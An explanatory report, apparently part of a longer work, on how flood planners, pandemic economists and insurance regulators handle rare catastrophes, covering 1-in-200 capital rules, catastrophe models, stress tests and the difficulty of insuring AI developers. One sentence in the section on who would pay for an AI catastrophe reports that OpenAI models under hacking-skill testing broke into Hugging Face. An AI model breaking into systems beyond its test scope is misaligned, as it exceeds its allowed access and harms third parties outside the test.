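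Weighing the cost of protection against the loss avoided gives weaker protection to places with less to lose. This is efficient, but it leaves the people who live there at greater risk. The Dutch flood standards that took effect in 2017 therefore combine cost-benefit results with a minimum level of protection for everyone behind a dike, whose chance of dying in a flood should be no more than 1 in 100,000 per year.

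### Paying for vaccine capacity before a pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) applies the same reasoning to vaccine factories. After scientists identified Covid-19, it took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population, and most of the delay came from expanding production. The paper proposes a programme that would cut the time to six months in the next pandemic. It would cost $60bn upfront, for factories and supplies that could make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, and $5bn a year to maintain them.

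The study compares this with waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible, which is a fairer test than comparing it with no vaccine at all. Its main assumptions are:

- a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has a yearly chance of about 1%
- there is an 80% chance that at least one type of vaccine works
- vaccination can prevent half of the remaining harm
- preventing a death is worth $1.3m, a worldwide average
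- the discount rate is 4%

On these figures, pandemics cost the world an average of $712bn a year in deaths, lost output and lost schooling. Building vaccine capacity in advance would bring 70% vaccine coverage about seven months sooner and avoid $539bn of losses, in present value, in the next serious pandemic alone. The extra cost is only $35bn in present value, leaving a net gain of $504bn, because the factories could make other vaccines between pandemics and governments would have less to build in a hurry.

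That result holds under large changes to any one assumption. Halving the chance of a pandemic reduces the gain to $293bn. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than assumed before waiting became the better choice, and the programme would still produce a net gain even if deaths were given no value. But several assumptions could be wrong together. If three of them were each too favourable by a factor of three, the gain would probably disappear.

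Under the rule, $60bn is too little. Glennerster and colleagues put the gain at $303bn for a $30bn programme, $504bn for $60bn and $705bn for $113bn, so increasing spending from $60bn to $113bn adds about $200bn. They kept to the $60bn programme because a larger one might run into political limits or rising costs that their model leaves out. Governments have tended to spend too little, and when the study appeared, manufacturers were already closing or converting some of the capacity built for Covid-19. One reason for the low spending is that each country benefits when others prepare, although the United States would still gain an estimated $61bn by acting alone.

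The calculation is least certain for the very worst pandemics. The study relies on a record of epidemics since 1600, in which a pandemic ten times as deadly is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in deadliness therefore adds roughly twice as much to expected deaths as the one before. Glennerster and colleagues capped deadliness at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, about 18 deaths per thousand people a year. When they raised the cap to human extinction, the expected loss rose from $712bn to $1,486bn a year and the programme's gain from $504bn to $1,255bn. More than half of the expected loss then came from pandemics deadlier than any in the record.

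### When the worst cases have no limit

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails can stop the expected-value rule from giving any answer.

His argument depends on whether, as losses grow, the value of an extra pound to the people who suffer them rises faster than the probability of such losses falls. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction *c* of its present level, an extra pound becomes 1/*c*^*r* times as valuable, where *r* measures aversion to risk. With *r* at 2, a pound is worth four times as much after consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much after it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose also that the chance of consumption falling to *c* or lower is proportional to *c*^*m*, where a higher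 *m* means that the chance shrinks faster as the falls get more severe.

If *m* is 3, a fall to a tenth of any given level is 1,000 times rarer than a fall to that level, but it makes a pound 100 times as valuable. Each further tenfold fall therefore adds a tenth as much to the average as the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. If *m* is 1.5, each tenfold fall is only about 32 times rarer, so it adds about three times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A society that followed the rule would then give up almost everything it had to avoid the catastrophe, however unlikely it was.

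Weitzman also argued that fat tails are hard to avoid. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, planners have to estimate its spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Allowing for that possibility gives their forecast a fatter tail, and no finite amount of data fully removes the effect. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares two probability distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% with the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million with the thin-tailed one. Analysts can hardly tell from evidence about moderate warming which distribution to use, but their choice could almost entirely determine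 the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should be willing to spend $10trn to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, and no society behaves like that. Nordhaus also thought that ancient climate records ruled out warming above about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. The theorem also doesn't include policies, and if no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect which policy to choose.

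Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With *m* at about 3, he calculated that *r* would have to be at least 4 for the average to grow without limit, which is more risk aversion than economists usually observe. But that threshold is too high. He estimated *m* from how often output fell by at least a given amount, and for an exponent of that kind the threshold is *m* rather than *m* + 1. For the deepest falls, his estimate of *m* was only 2.36, with a wide margin of error, which is not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman used for *r*. National slumps are also a poor guide to a catastrophe that leaves no country able to help the others.

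Weitzman called the infinite answer a "side show". Setting a limit on the possible loss makes the answer finite, and he set one himself. But he objected that the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows how to choose.

Nordhaus suggested a check for this. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, and therefore bans building within 100 m of a fault. The analyst repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and lower. If the distance soon stops changing, the rule is working. If it keeps growing to 200 m, 400 m and 1,000 m, the analyst cannot use expected value to decide where to stop. The vaccine programme passes a version of this check, because including more extreme events strengthens the case for building it, though its best size is less certain.

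### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a finite answer may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic might be wrong. The full probability has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

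Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument behind such a figure is flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, then the second part of the sum is one in a billion. That is 10^31 times the original estimate, which therefore has almost no effect on the total.

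A flawed argument does not make the disaster likely, however, because the mistake might be harmless or might even have exaggerated the danger. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, which gives some reassurance even if a particular theory is wrong. If two arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Planners still have to estimate the probability of disaster if every argument fails, but they at least know that this estimate is a guess.

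The problem is much smaller for ordinary disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that engineers have missed a weakness under the invented dike that would let it fail about once in 500 years at any height. This adds 1 in 50,000 to the yearly chance of a flood, raising it from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 11,600. But if the engineers had built the dike high enough for a calculated chance of one in a million, the actual chance would be about 1 in 48,000, roughly 21 times worse. Beyond a certain height, raising the dike further adds almost no safety. Finding and repairing the weakness would save €400,000 a year in expected losses, which is worth up to €20m today. Planners who calculate a very small probability should therefore consider spending any additional money on checking the calculation.

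### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If an organization goes by expected value, a large enough loss justifies spending on protection however unlikely it is. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens or promises something immense. A planner might receive a letter asking for £1m to prevent a catastrophe. If the planner gives the warning one chance in 10^15 of being true and the claimed loss is £10^24, the expected loss is £1bn, so the planner should apparently pay. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the writer could keep the expected loss the same by claiming a loss a thousand times larger.

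One reply is that the probability we assign to a claim should fall as the claimed loss grows. A writer can easily add zeros to a claim, so one a thousand times as large may be more than a thousand times less believable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking even small chances of catastrophe seriously, recommends considering who is raising the concern. That helps readers dismiss cranks, but it helps less when a careful scientist describes a very unlikely mechanism with almost unlimited consequences.

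Another reply is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), partly because each person has only one life, which is too short for very rare gains and losses to average out. Van Dantzig had a similar worry about countries. Ignoring tiny probabilities also matches how people live, since almost everyone accepts tiny risks of death for small conveniences.

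It is hard to choose the probability below which a risk should be ignored. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men give that chance no thought. Scenario D, with its £300bn loss, has a central estimate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so a slight change in the estimate would determine whether D goes to the top of the list by expected loss or gets nothing.

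Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how planners divide it up. The invented dike's yearly flood probability of 1 in 15,000 is below Buffon's line, so a planner could ignore it. Over ten years, the chance is about 1 in 1,500, well above the line. A country with 100 such dikes, each protecting a separate area and failing independently, would have a flood somewhere about once in 150 years, even though planners could ignore each dike on its own. Planners could avoid the worst of these contradictions by applying the cut-off to the combined risk over the whole life of a decision, but they would still have to choose the cut-off.

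This kind of cut-off matters only for dangers that people think are extremely unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that AI is not one of them, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

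## Return-period standards: why insurers hold capital for a 1-in-200 year

Insurance regulators avoid most arguments about tiny probabilities by setting a fixed threshold. An insurer in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. Britain kept this figure when it wrote its own version of the rules after leaving the EU.

Capital here means what an insurer would have left after setting aside enough to pay everything it expects to owe. Premiums should cover the claims of an average year, and capital is for much worse years. The legal text, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the requirement at the insurer's value at risk "subject to a confidence level of 99,5 % over a one-year period". Value at risk is the loss that an insurer should exceed only with a stated probability, here 0.5% a year, or 1 year in 200.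 The calculation includes falling investments, defaulting borrowers and operational failures as well as claims. It leaves out damage to reputation, the results of bad strategy, and any risk that is not "quantifiable".

The capital requirement is meant to ensure that insurers "can survive difficult periods and pay claims as they fall due", according to the law firm Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024). An insurer whose capital falls below the requirement can stay open, but it must give its supervisor a plan to rebuild its capital. It risks losing its licence only if its capital falls below a second, much lower minimum.

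The 0.5% standard applies to each company separately, so a group of insurers can all meet it whether they would fail at different times or all at once. If 200 insurers hold exactly the required capital and their bad years are independent, an average of about one runs out of capital each year, and the others can take on its customers. If all 200 insure the same stretch of coast, they might go two centuries without a failure and then all fail together.

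### How a catastrophe model works

Few insurers have 200 years of records, and old records describe towns that have since grown. Insurers therefore estimate the 1-in-200 loss with a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of disasters and the claims they would cause.

For hurricanes, the modellers start with a catalogue of tens of thousands of invented but physically plausible storms, each with an estimated yearly probability. The model calculates the wind speed each storm would produce at every insured address. Engineers supply damage curves, which convert wind speed into the share of a building's value the storm would destroy. The model then applies the terms of each policy.

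Suppose a storm destroys 20% of a house worth £300,000, causing £60,000 of damage. The owner pays the first £10,000 and the insurer pays £50,000. If the storm does the same to 40,000 insured houses, the insurer owes £2bn. But it has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, covering losses between £0.5bn and £1.5bn. The reinsurer pays £1bn and the insurer pays the other £1bn.

The model repeats this for thousands of simulated years, drawing storms at random according to their probabilities, and adds up the insurer's losses in each year. Sorting the years from worst to best gives a loss curve, which shows how often the insurer would lose more than any given amount.

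Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, collects these results before each year begins. In *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Lloyd's asks each syndicate for its average yearly loss from catastrophes and its 1-in-200 loss, along with the simulated events or years behind its natural disaster forecasts. Because the models may be wrong, syndicates must also report how their capital would change if losses from their most important type of disaster in one region were 25% higher than modelled. This test excludes American windstorms, which have a separate test.

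### The losses beyond the line

Suppose an insurer's model simulates 1,000 years of losses. The five worst losses are £12bn, £4bn, £1.5bn, £1.2bn and £1.1bn, and the sixth-worst is £1.0bn. Five years in 1,000 is 0.5%, so the 99.5% value at risk is about £1.0bn. If the worst loss were £24bn, the insurer would still need only about £1.0bn of capital.

A regulator who wants a measure to reflect the size of the worst losses can average them. The five worst years average £3.96bn, or £6.36bn if the £12bn loss becomes £24bn. The Swiss Solvency Test uses this kind of average, called tail value at risk, but over the worst 1% of years, or ten in 1,000. If the seventh- to eleventh-worst losses are £0.95bn, £0.9bn, £0.85bn, £0.8bn and £0.8bn, the measures compare as follows.

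| Measure | Worst year costs £12bn | Worst year costs £24bn | Simulation happens to miss that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% value at risk | £1.0bn | £1.0bn | £0.95bn |
| Average of the worst five years | £3.96bn | £6.36bn | £1.76bn |
| Average of the worst ten years (Swiss rule) | £2.43bn | £3.63bn | £1.31bn |

The last column shows the weakness of averages. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 simulated years, and the average of the worst five is then less than half as large. Modellers can fix this by simulating more years, but that won't correct a mistake about how likely or costly the disaster is. The Swiss rule makes capital depend on the part of the curve that modellers know least about, a problem the European rule avoids by leaving that part out.

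The Swiss and European rules give similar results for risks that follow a bell curve. The Swiss figure is then about 2.67 standard deviations above the average loss, and the European one about 2.58. This may be why the Swiss regulator, FINMA, can describe its rule in *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) as surviving a "once-in-a-century negative event" without sounding much laxer than its neighbours. The two rules diverge for risks such as catastrophes, where a few years are far worse than all the others.

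Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, reports in its *Financial Condition Report 2025* that its four main categories of risk total $35.4bn for 2026 when measured separately. It then subtracts $15.7bn because a terrible year for hurricanes is unlikely also to be a terrible year for deaths and investments, leaving $19.8bn. That subtraction depends on assumptions about which losses happen together, and in early 2020 a pandemic and a stock-market crash arrived in the same month. Swiss Re has room for error, since its capital is two and a half times the Swiss requirement.

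A value-at-risk rule also gives insurers a reason to sell cover against very rare events. If a policy pays out only in years that are already among the worst five in 1,000, the insurer collects the premium and needs no extra capital. Lloyd's limits this by requiring that a syndicate's 1-in-500 loss be no more than 135% of its 1-in-200 loss. The insurer in the example would fail, because its 1-in-500 loss (the third-worst) is £1.5bn, or 150% of its £1.0bn 1-in-200 loss. But it would pass if the third-worst loss were £1.3bn, even with the £4bn and £12bn years unchanged, because the test ignores the size of losses beyond the 1-in-500 level.

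Regulators could require enough capital to cover every simulated year, which in the example would take another £11bn. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for tying up their money, customers would have to pay another £550m a year in premiums. The additional capital would pay claims averaging only £14.8m a year. On those figures, it makes sense for a single insurer to hold capital up to around the 1-in-200 standard and for somebody else to deal with larger losses.

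### Exclusions and state pools

Insurers keep many of the worst events off their loss curves by refusing to cover them. Ordinary property policies exclude war, and most exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological losses. Such events could damage thousands of insured buildings at once, and no modeller has a useful catalogue of them. With some exceptions, Lloyd's requires syndicates to get permission before covering either group of risks and to report how much they have at stake in each region.

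Insurers can also withdraw cover when a danger becomes more likely. On 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, they removed war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and most shipowners could not afford to sail without it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An exclusion reduces the insurer's risk but does not make the disaster smaller, so the loss stays with the shipowner, the household or the taxpayer.

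Governments have sometimes taken on risks that insurers refuse to cover. After the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism damage to British commercial property. The government and the insurers then set up Pool Re, a fund that collects premiums from insurers and can borrow from the Treasury if claims exhaust it. Under a 2002 law passed after the September 11 attacks, American insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay a first layer of claims themselves. The federal government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a yearly limit of $100bn for the whole programme.

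Nuclear power has the oldest arrangement of the three. Private insurers would not fully cover reactors at any price the operators could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators now buy about $500m of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. The act limits their liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining harm.

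### Hurricane Andrew and Covid-19

Before the 1990s, most American insurers estimated hurricane losses from their own claims over recent decades. Few major hurricanes had struck in that period, while many houses had been built along the Florida coast. In 1986 an industry research council studied how insurers would cope with two $7bn hurricanes in one year, which it considered an extreme test. Hurricane Andrew alone cost insurers about $15.5bn when it struck south of Miami in August 1992, and about a dozen of them failed. The storm would have done far more damage had it hit the centre of Miami.

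Hurricane Andrew led insurers to adopt catastrophe models, which a few firms had been selling since the late 1980s with little success. Florida also created a state fund in 1993 to reinsure hurricane losses. Before Andrew, insurers had mistakenly estimated the 1-in-200 loss from a few decades of claims. Dutch engineers had the same problem before van Dantzig, when they built dikes to match the highest flood on record.

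The business-interruption claims of 2020 showed that insurers' calculations can also be wrong about which losses their policies cover. Most British business policies paid for lost income only if something had physically damaged the premises, but some also covered closures caused by an infectious disease nearby. Insurers had written those clauses for local outbreaks and argued that they did not cover a national lockdown. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled mostly for the policyholders. The financial regulator had estimated that the dispute could affect 370,000 policyholders and about 700 types of policy. The insurers' trade association raised its estimate of business-interruption claims from about £900m early in the pandemic to about £2bn after the ruling.

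British insurers could afford these claims, so the capital rule worked. But even a perfect model of how diseases spread would not have predicted the bill, because the insurers had misjudged what their policies covered. A loss curve that includes only the events an insurer believes it has insured will be too low if a court decides that the contract covers more.

### Insuring AI

Insurers wrote most current business policies before companies began using generative AI, so the policies usually neither mention nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover, and insurers have good reason to dislike it after the Covid-19 claims.

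Many American insurers have responded with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced one for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions this year, and CSIS, a think tank in Washington, cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because somebody accused it of using AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, with no state-approved product to replace the cover. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve, however, and AIG has no current plans to use the one it obtained.

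Some British insurers have instead begun to state that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. One of them, CFC, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. A few specialists insure AI directly, with limits of $25m to $50m per customer. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, agrees an error rate with the customer for a particular AI tool and pays if the tool exceeds that rate. Insurers can cover this kind of risk in the ordinary way because they can test the tool and errors are frequent enough to count.

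Frontier developers need much more cover than this. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In October 2026 the company told prospective shareholders that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for an AI catastrophe (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

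An insurer that tried to build a catastrophe model for a frontier AI developer would lack what it needs at every step. There is no catalogue of AI catastrophes to simulate, although AI researchers have started to model some of the ways one could happen, and each new generation of AI models changes the danger. Insurers often don't know which of their customers use which AI model, so they cannot list what is exposed. They also have no damage curve, and the AI-related losses that CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by an airline's chatbot, to $1.5bn, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Policy terms are uncertain too. For example, a cyber policy may cover the actions of a "user", but it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as one.

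Adding up the losses is harder still, because thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing £1m through an AI failure. The expected loss is £100m a year. If the failures are independent, the 99.5% value at risk is only about £127m, because the total number of failures varies little from year to year. If all the customers use one model, with a 1% yearly chance of failing for everyone at once, the expected loss is still £100m but the value at risk is £10bn.

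If the shared failure has a yearly chance of 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, it is rarer than the 1-in-200 threshold, and the value at risk drops from £10bn to zero. Nobody has the data to tell these two probabilities apart for a frontier AI model, so an insurer cannot know whether the rule requires it to hold £10bn or nothing.

Optimists point to cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s with small limits and grew into a large market after a series of major breaches produced enough claims to study. AI insurance could develop the same way for chatbot errors, copyright disputes and discrimination claims. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to develop, and insurers would learn little about a catastrophe from a long record of moderate losses, for the same reason that Weitzman thought moderate warming was a poor guide to extreme warming.

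### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

An insurer's capital protects its policyholders, and a regulator checks that the money is there. AI developers have no comparable duty to the people their systems might harm. In most cases, OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. People without a contract can sue for more, but they must first show that the developer is liable. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the matter, asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing to strengthen defences across the field. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

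A company can lose no more than it has. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has about $131bn on hand and roughly $800bn of commitments to buy computing, so the cash is hardly a disaster reserve. Even if all the cash were available, a $1trn catastrophe would leave about $869bn unpaid. The business is worth more than its cash, but a disaster caused by its own product would probably destroy much of that value.

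This weakens the reason to prepare. Suppose a developer with $131bn can spend $1bn a year on a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of a $1trn catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.1%. The measure avoids $2bn a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying, but the developer's own expected loss falls by only $262m. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay for most of the harm. Its managers may still buy the measure out of conscience, to protect the company's reputation or because a regulator insists.

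Extending the 99.5% rule to developers would not solve this. Both probabilities in the example are below 0.5% a year, so a developer could meet the standard without holding any capital against the catastrophe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. A subsidiary can be a convenient way to set money aside, but unless it buys outside reinsurance, any payout still comes from the developer's own money. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make developers buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' safety work and charge careless ones more, provided they could tell which ones were careless. Cyber insurers mostly couldn't tell which customers were careless, and competed on price instead. A shared fund like the nuclear operators' would also be harder to run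 for AI. The nuclear fund covers about a hundred American reactors in known places under one regulator. Only a handful of frontier developers could contribute to an AI fund, and a faulty model could cause damage in thousands of businesses at once.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses above an industry-funded layer. Taxpayers would then be openly responsible for losses that private capital could not cover, and Congress could make safety requirements a condition of the support. Without such conditions, developers would bear even less of the cost of an accident. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing tells investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No fund could compensate anyone for extinction, but after a smaller catastrophe, the people harmed will bear whatever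 losses the developer and its insurers cannot pay, unless a government then decides to compensate them.

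## Stress tests: checking whether an organization would survive a stated event

In a stress test, somebody names an event, and each organization works out what it would lose. Unlike a return-period standard, the test doesn't require the event to meet a minimum probability.

Lloyd's of London has used such tests since the 1990s, and Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* gives the current list. Every syndicate must report its losses from eleven kinds of event that could hurt most of the market:

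- two windstorms in a row on the American Atlantic coast
- single windstorms in Florida, the Gulf of Mexico, Europe and Japan
- earthquakes in California, Japan and the New Madrid zone of the central United States
- a British flood
- terrorism
- cyber risks

Syndicates report on six more specialized events, such as an aviation collision, only if the loss would exceed a set amount. Each syndicate must also write two scenarios of its own for large losses that the rest of the list doesn't cover.

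### From a hurricane to a syndicate's limits

For the Florida windstorm scenario, Lloyd's describes the storm and states the insured loss for the whole industry, which in recent years has been around $130bn for a hurricane that hits Miami. A syndicate then estimates its own gross loss by finding a similar storm in its catastrophe model or by applying damage percentages to the buildings it insures. To get its final net loss, it subtracts what its reinsurers would pay and adds the extra premium that many reinsurance contracts require to restore cover after a claim.

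Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance* limits a syndicate's gross loss to 80% of its economic capital plus its forecast profit, and its final net loss to 30%. Economic capital is the amount Lloyd's requires the syndicate to hold, a 1-in-200 requirement plus a margin.

Suppose a syndicate has $380m of economic capital and expects a $20m profit. Its limits are $320m gross and $120m net. Its reinsurers pay up to $200m once a loss passes $50m.

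| | Scenario as stated | Losses 10% higher | Reinsurers pay only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | $300m | $330m | $300m |
| Paid by reinsurers | $200m | $200m | $100m |
| Premium to restore cover | $15m | $15m | $15m |
| Final net loss | $115m | $145m | $215m |

The syndicate stays within both limits in the scenario as stated. But its reinsurance runs out at $250m, so if the storm cost 10% more, the syndicate would bear all of the extra $30m and break both limits. The last column shows why Lloyd's also limits gross losses. One hurricane brings reinsurers claims from many insurers at once, and if reinsurers paid only half of what they owed, this syndicate would lose more than half of its capital and profit.

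A syndicate at the 30% limit could survive three such events in a year with a tenth of its capital and profit left. Lloyd's wants the market to be able to withstand several catastrophes in one year, as it had to in 2005, when hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma struck within two months.

Syndicates file these results twice a year and must warn Lloyd's beforehand if they expect to break a limit. Lloyd's exempts syndicates with their own capital models from the limits on the two scenarios they write themselves, but applies those limits to syndicates that use its standard model. The exemption is sensible in one way, because a syndicate facing a penalty for describing its worst event would have good reason to describe a milder one.

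### Who chooses the events

Lloyd's writes the compulsory scenarios with a lot of help from the firms that will take the test. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, designed an earlier set of cyber scenarios with Lloyd's underwriting staff, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and people who work in the market, according to an announcement on Business Wire. The three scenarios were a cloud outage, a power or infrastructure outage and a major malware attack.

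Syndicates later questioned whether the cyber scenarios were still relevant. In late 2025 Lloyd's began developing four new ones with modelling firms and the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for the market's underwriters. In 2026 syndicates report on the old scenarios as usual and also estimate their losses from the new ones on the same two dates, so Lloyd's can compare the results.

Members of the Lloyd's Market Association are also helping to write new political scenarios. The association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026) mentions a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop". Older scenarios can become hard to use. The association's *EMWG*, a summary of another committee's meeting, describes trouble running the British flood scenario in one company's newer models.

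Firms have an interest in choosing events they would survive. But they also know what they have insured, and outsiders might write a scenario whose losses nobody could calculate. The side-by-side comparison of cyber scenarios offers some protection against easy choices, because Lloyd's will see if the new ones produce much smaller losses, but it won't reveal events that nobody proposed.

Lloyd's also tests whether firms could keep working during a disruption. Lloyd's *2025 Market Wide Scenario Exercise Report* (2026) describes a simulated cyberattack that cut a large broker off from the market for two weeks. About 84% of firms expected to keep disruption to important services within the limits they had set themselves. However, 20% had no procedure for disconnecting a broker, 28% had none for reconnecting one, and manual workarounds proved hard to scale up for a longer outage. The 84% figure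 is also based on firms' own estimates, because no broker was actually disconnected.

### A test that unfolds over three weeks

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran its first dynamic stress test. The Bank had planned workshops on logistics beforehand, but firms learned the details of each event only as the test unfolded. The hypothetical events were an earthquake on the American west coast, a Gulf hurricane, a British windstorm, European floods, a ransomware attack on manufacturers and a fall in financial markets.

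Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026) describes this process for the windstorm, which the PRA named Nevis. Verisk, which makes catastrophe models, sent its customers a similar storm from its own catalogue on 7 May and kept checking how well it matched as more information arrived. By 14 May the PRA's estimates of the industry's loss had narrowed to £12–16bn. Verisk's storm would cost £14.5bn in the UK and has a return period of about 140 years. Each insurer could use that storm to estimate losses on its own policies while still dealing with the hurricane and the earthquake.

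The PRA published the results on 23 November. None of the 25 insurers, which included the Lloyd's market as a whole, fell below its capital requirement, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The fall in financial markets reduced the sector's capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%.

Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the gross losses, so insurers bore £28 of every £100 in claims. If reinsurers had paid only half of what they owed, insurers would have borne £64. No reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the losses from any one event, which makes a shortfall that large less likely. But some insurers shared their cover with sister companies that might need it at the same time. Most insurers would also have broken their internal risk limits without measures such as asking a parent company for money, and the PRA did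 not test whether the parents would have had the money.

The Prudential Regulation Authority gave every insurer the same ransomware scenario, so it could see how much their loss estimates differed. The estimates varied a great deal because insurers had little past data and knew too little about which technology their customers relied on. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) also reported weak cyber data.

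Insurers complained about the test before the results came out. A trade body told Reuters that so many disasters in so short a time were "very unlikely" (Seers and Tinson, 2026, *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*). That is true. If three of the events were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of all three in one year would be one in a million, and within three weeks it would be far smaller.

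The PRA was mainly testing how firms manage a crisis, so it mattered more that the events were demanding than that they were likely. Some firms had to cancel staff leave and bring in experts at short notice. They cited this as evidence that the test was too burdensome, but it also showed them how few people they could call on in a real emergency. KPMG (2026) objected more convincingly that firms in a real crisis would have market data and messages from trade bodies to guide them. Some of the strain therefore came from the exercise itself. The PRA has no plans to repeat the exercise before 2029.

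### Starting from the failure

In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European Union's stress test with about twice the capital it needed. By October, governments were breaking it up. The test checked whether a recession would use up banks' capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions stopped lending to it.

A fair defense of stress tests is that preparing for one event often helps with others. Capital set aside for a Florida hurricane, for example, can also cover losses from a Japanese earthquake. But capital doesn't help with every event, and Dexia's could not replace the funding its lenders had provided.

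A reverse stress test starts from the organization's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring these tests after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Bank of England now expects insurers to include them in their own risk assessments. Managers first define failure precisely, then look for combinations of events that would cause it, judge which are plausible, and decide what to change or which warning signs to watch.

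For the invented syndicate, failure could mean losing all $400m of its capital and profit. A hurricane alone would do this if the gross loss reached $585m, almost twice the $300m loss in the Florida scenario. Even the $300m hurricane would be enough if the reinsurers paid nothing and the syndicate's investments fell by $100m. The Florida scenario includes neither problem, but one very large hurricane could cause both by bankrupting reinsurers and forcing insurers everywhere to sell investments to pay claims.

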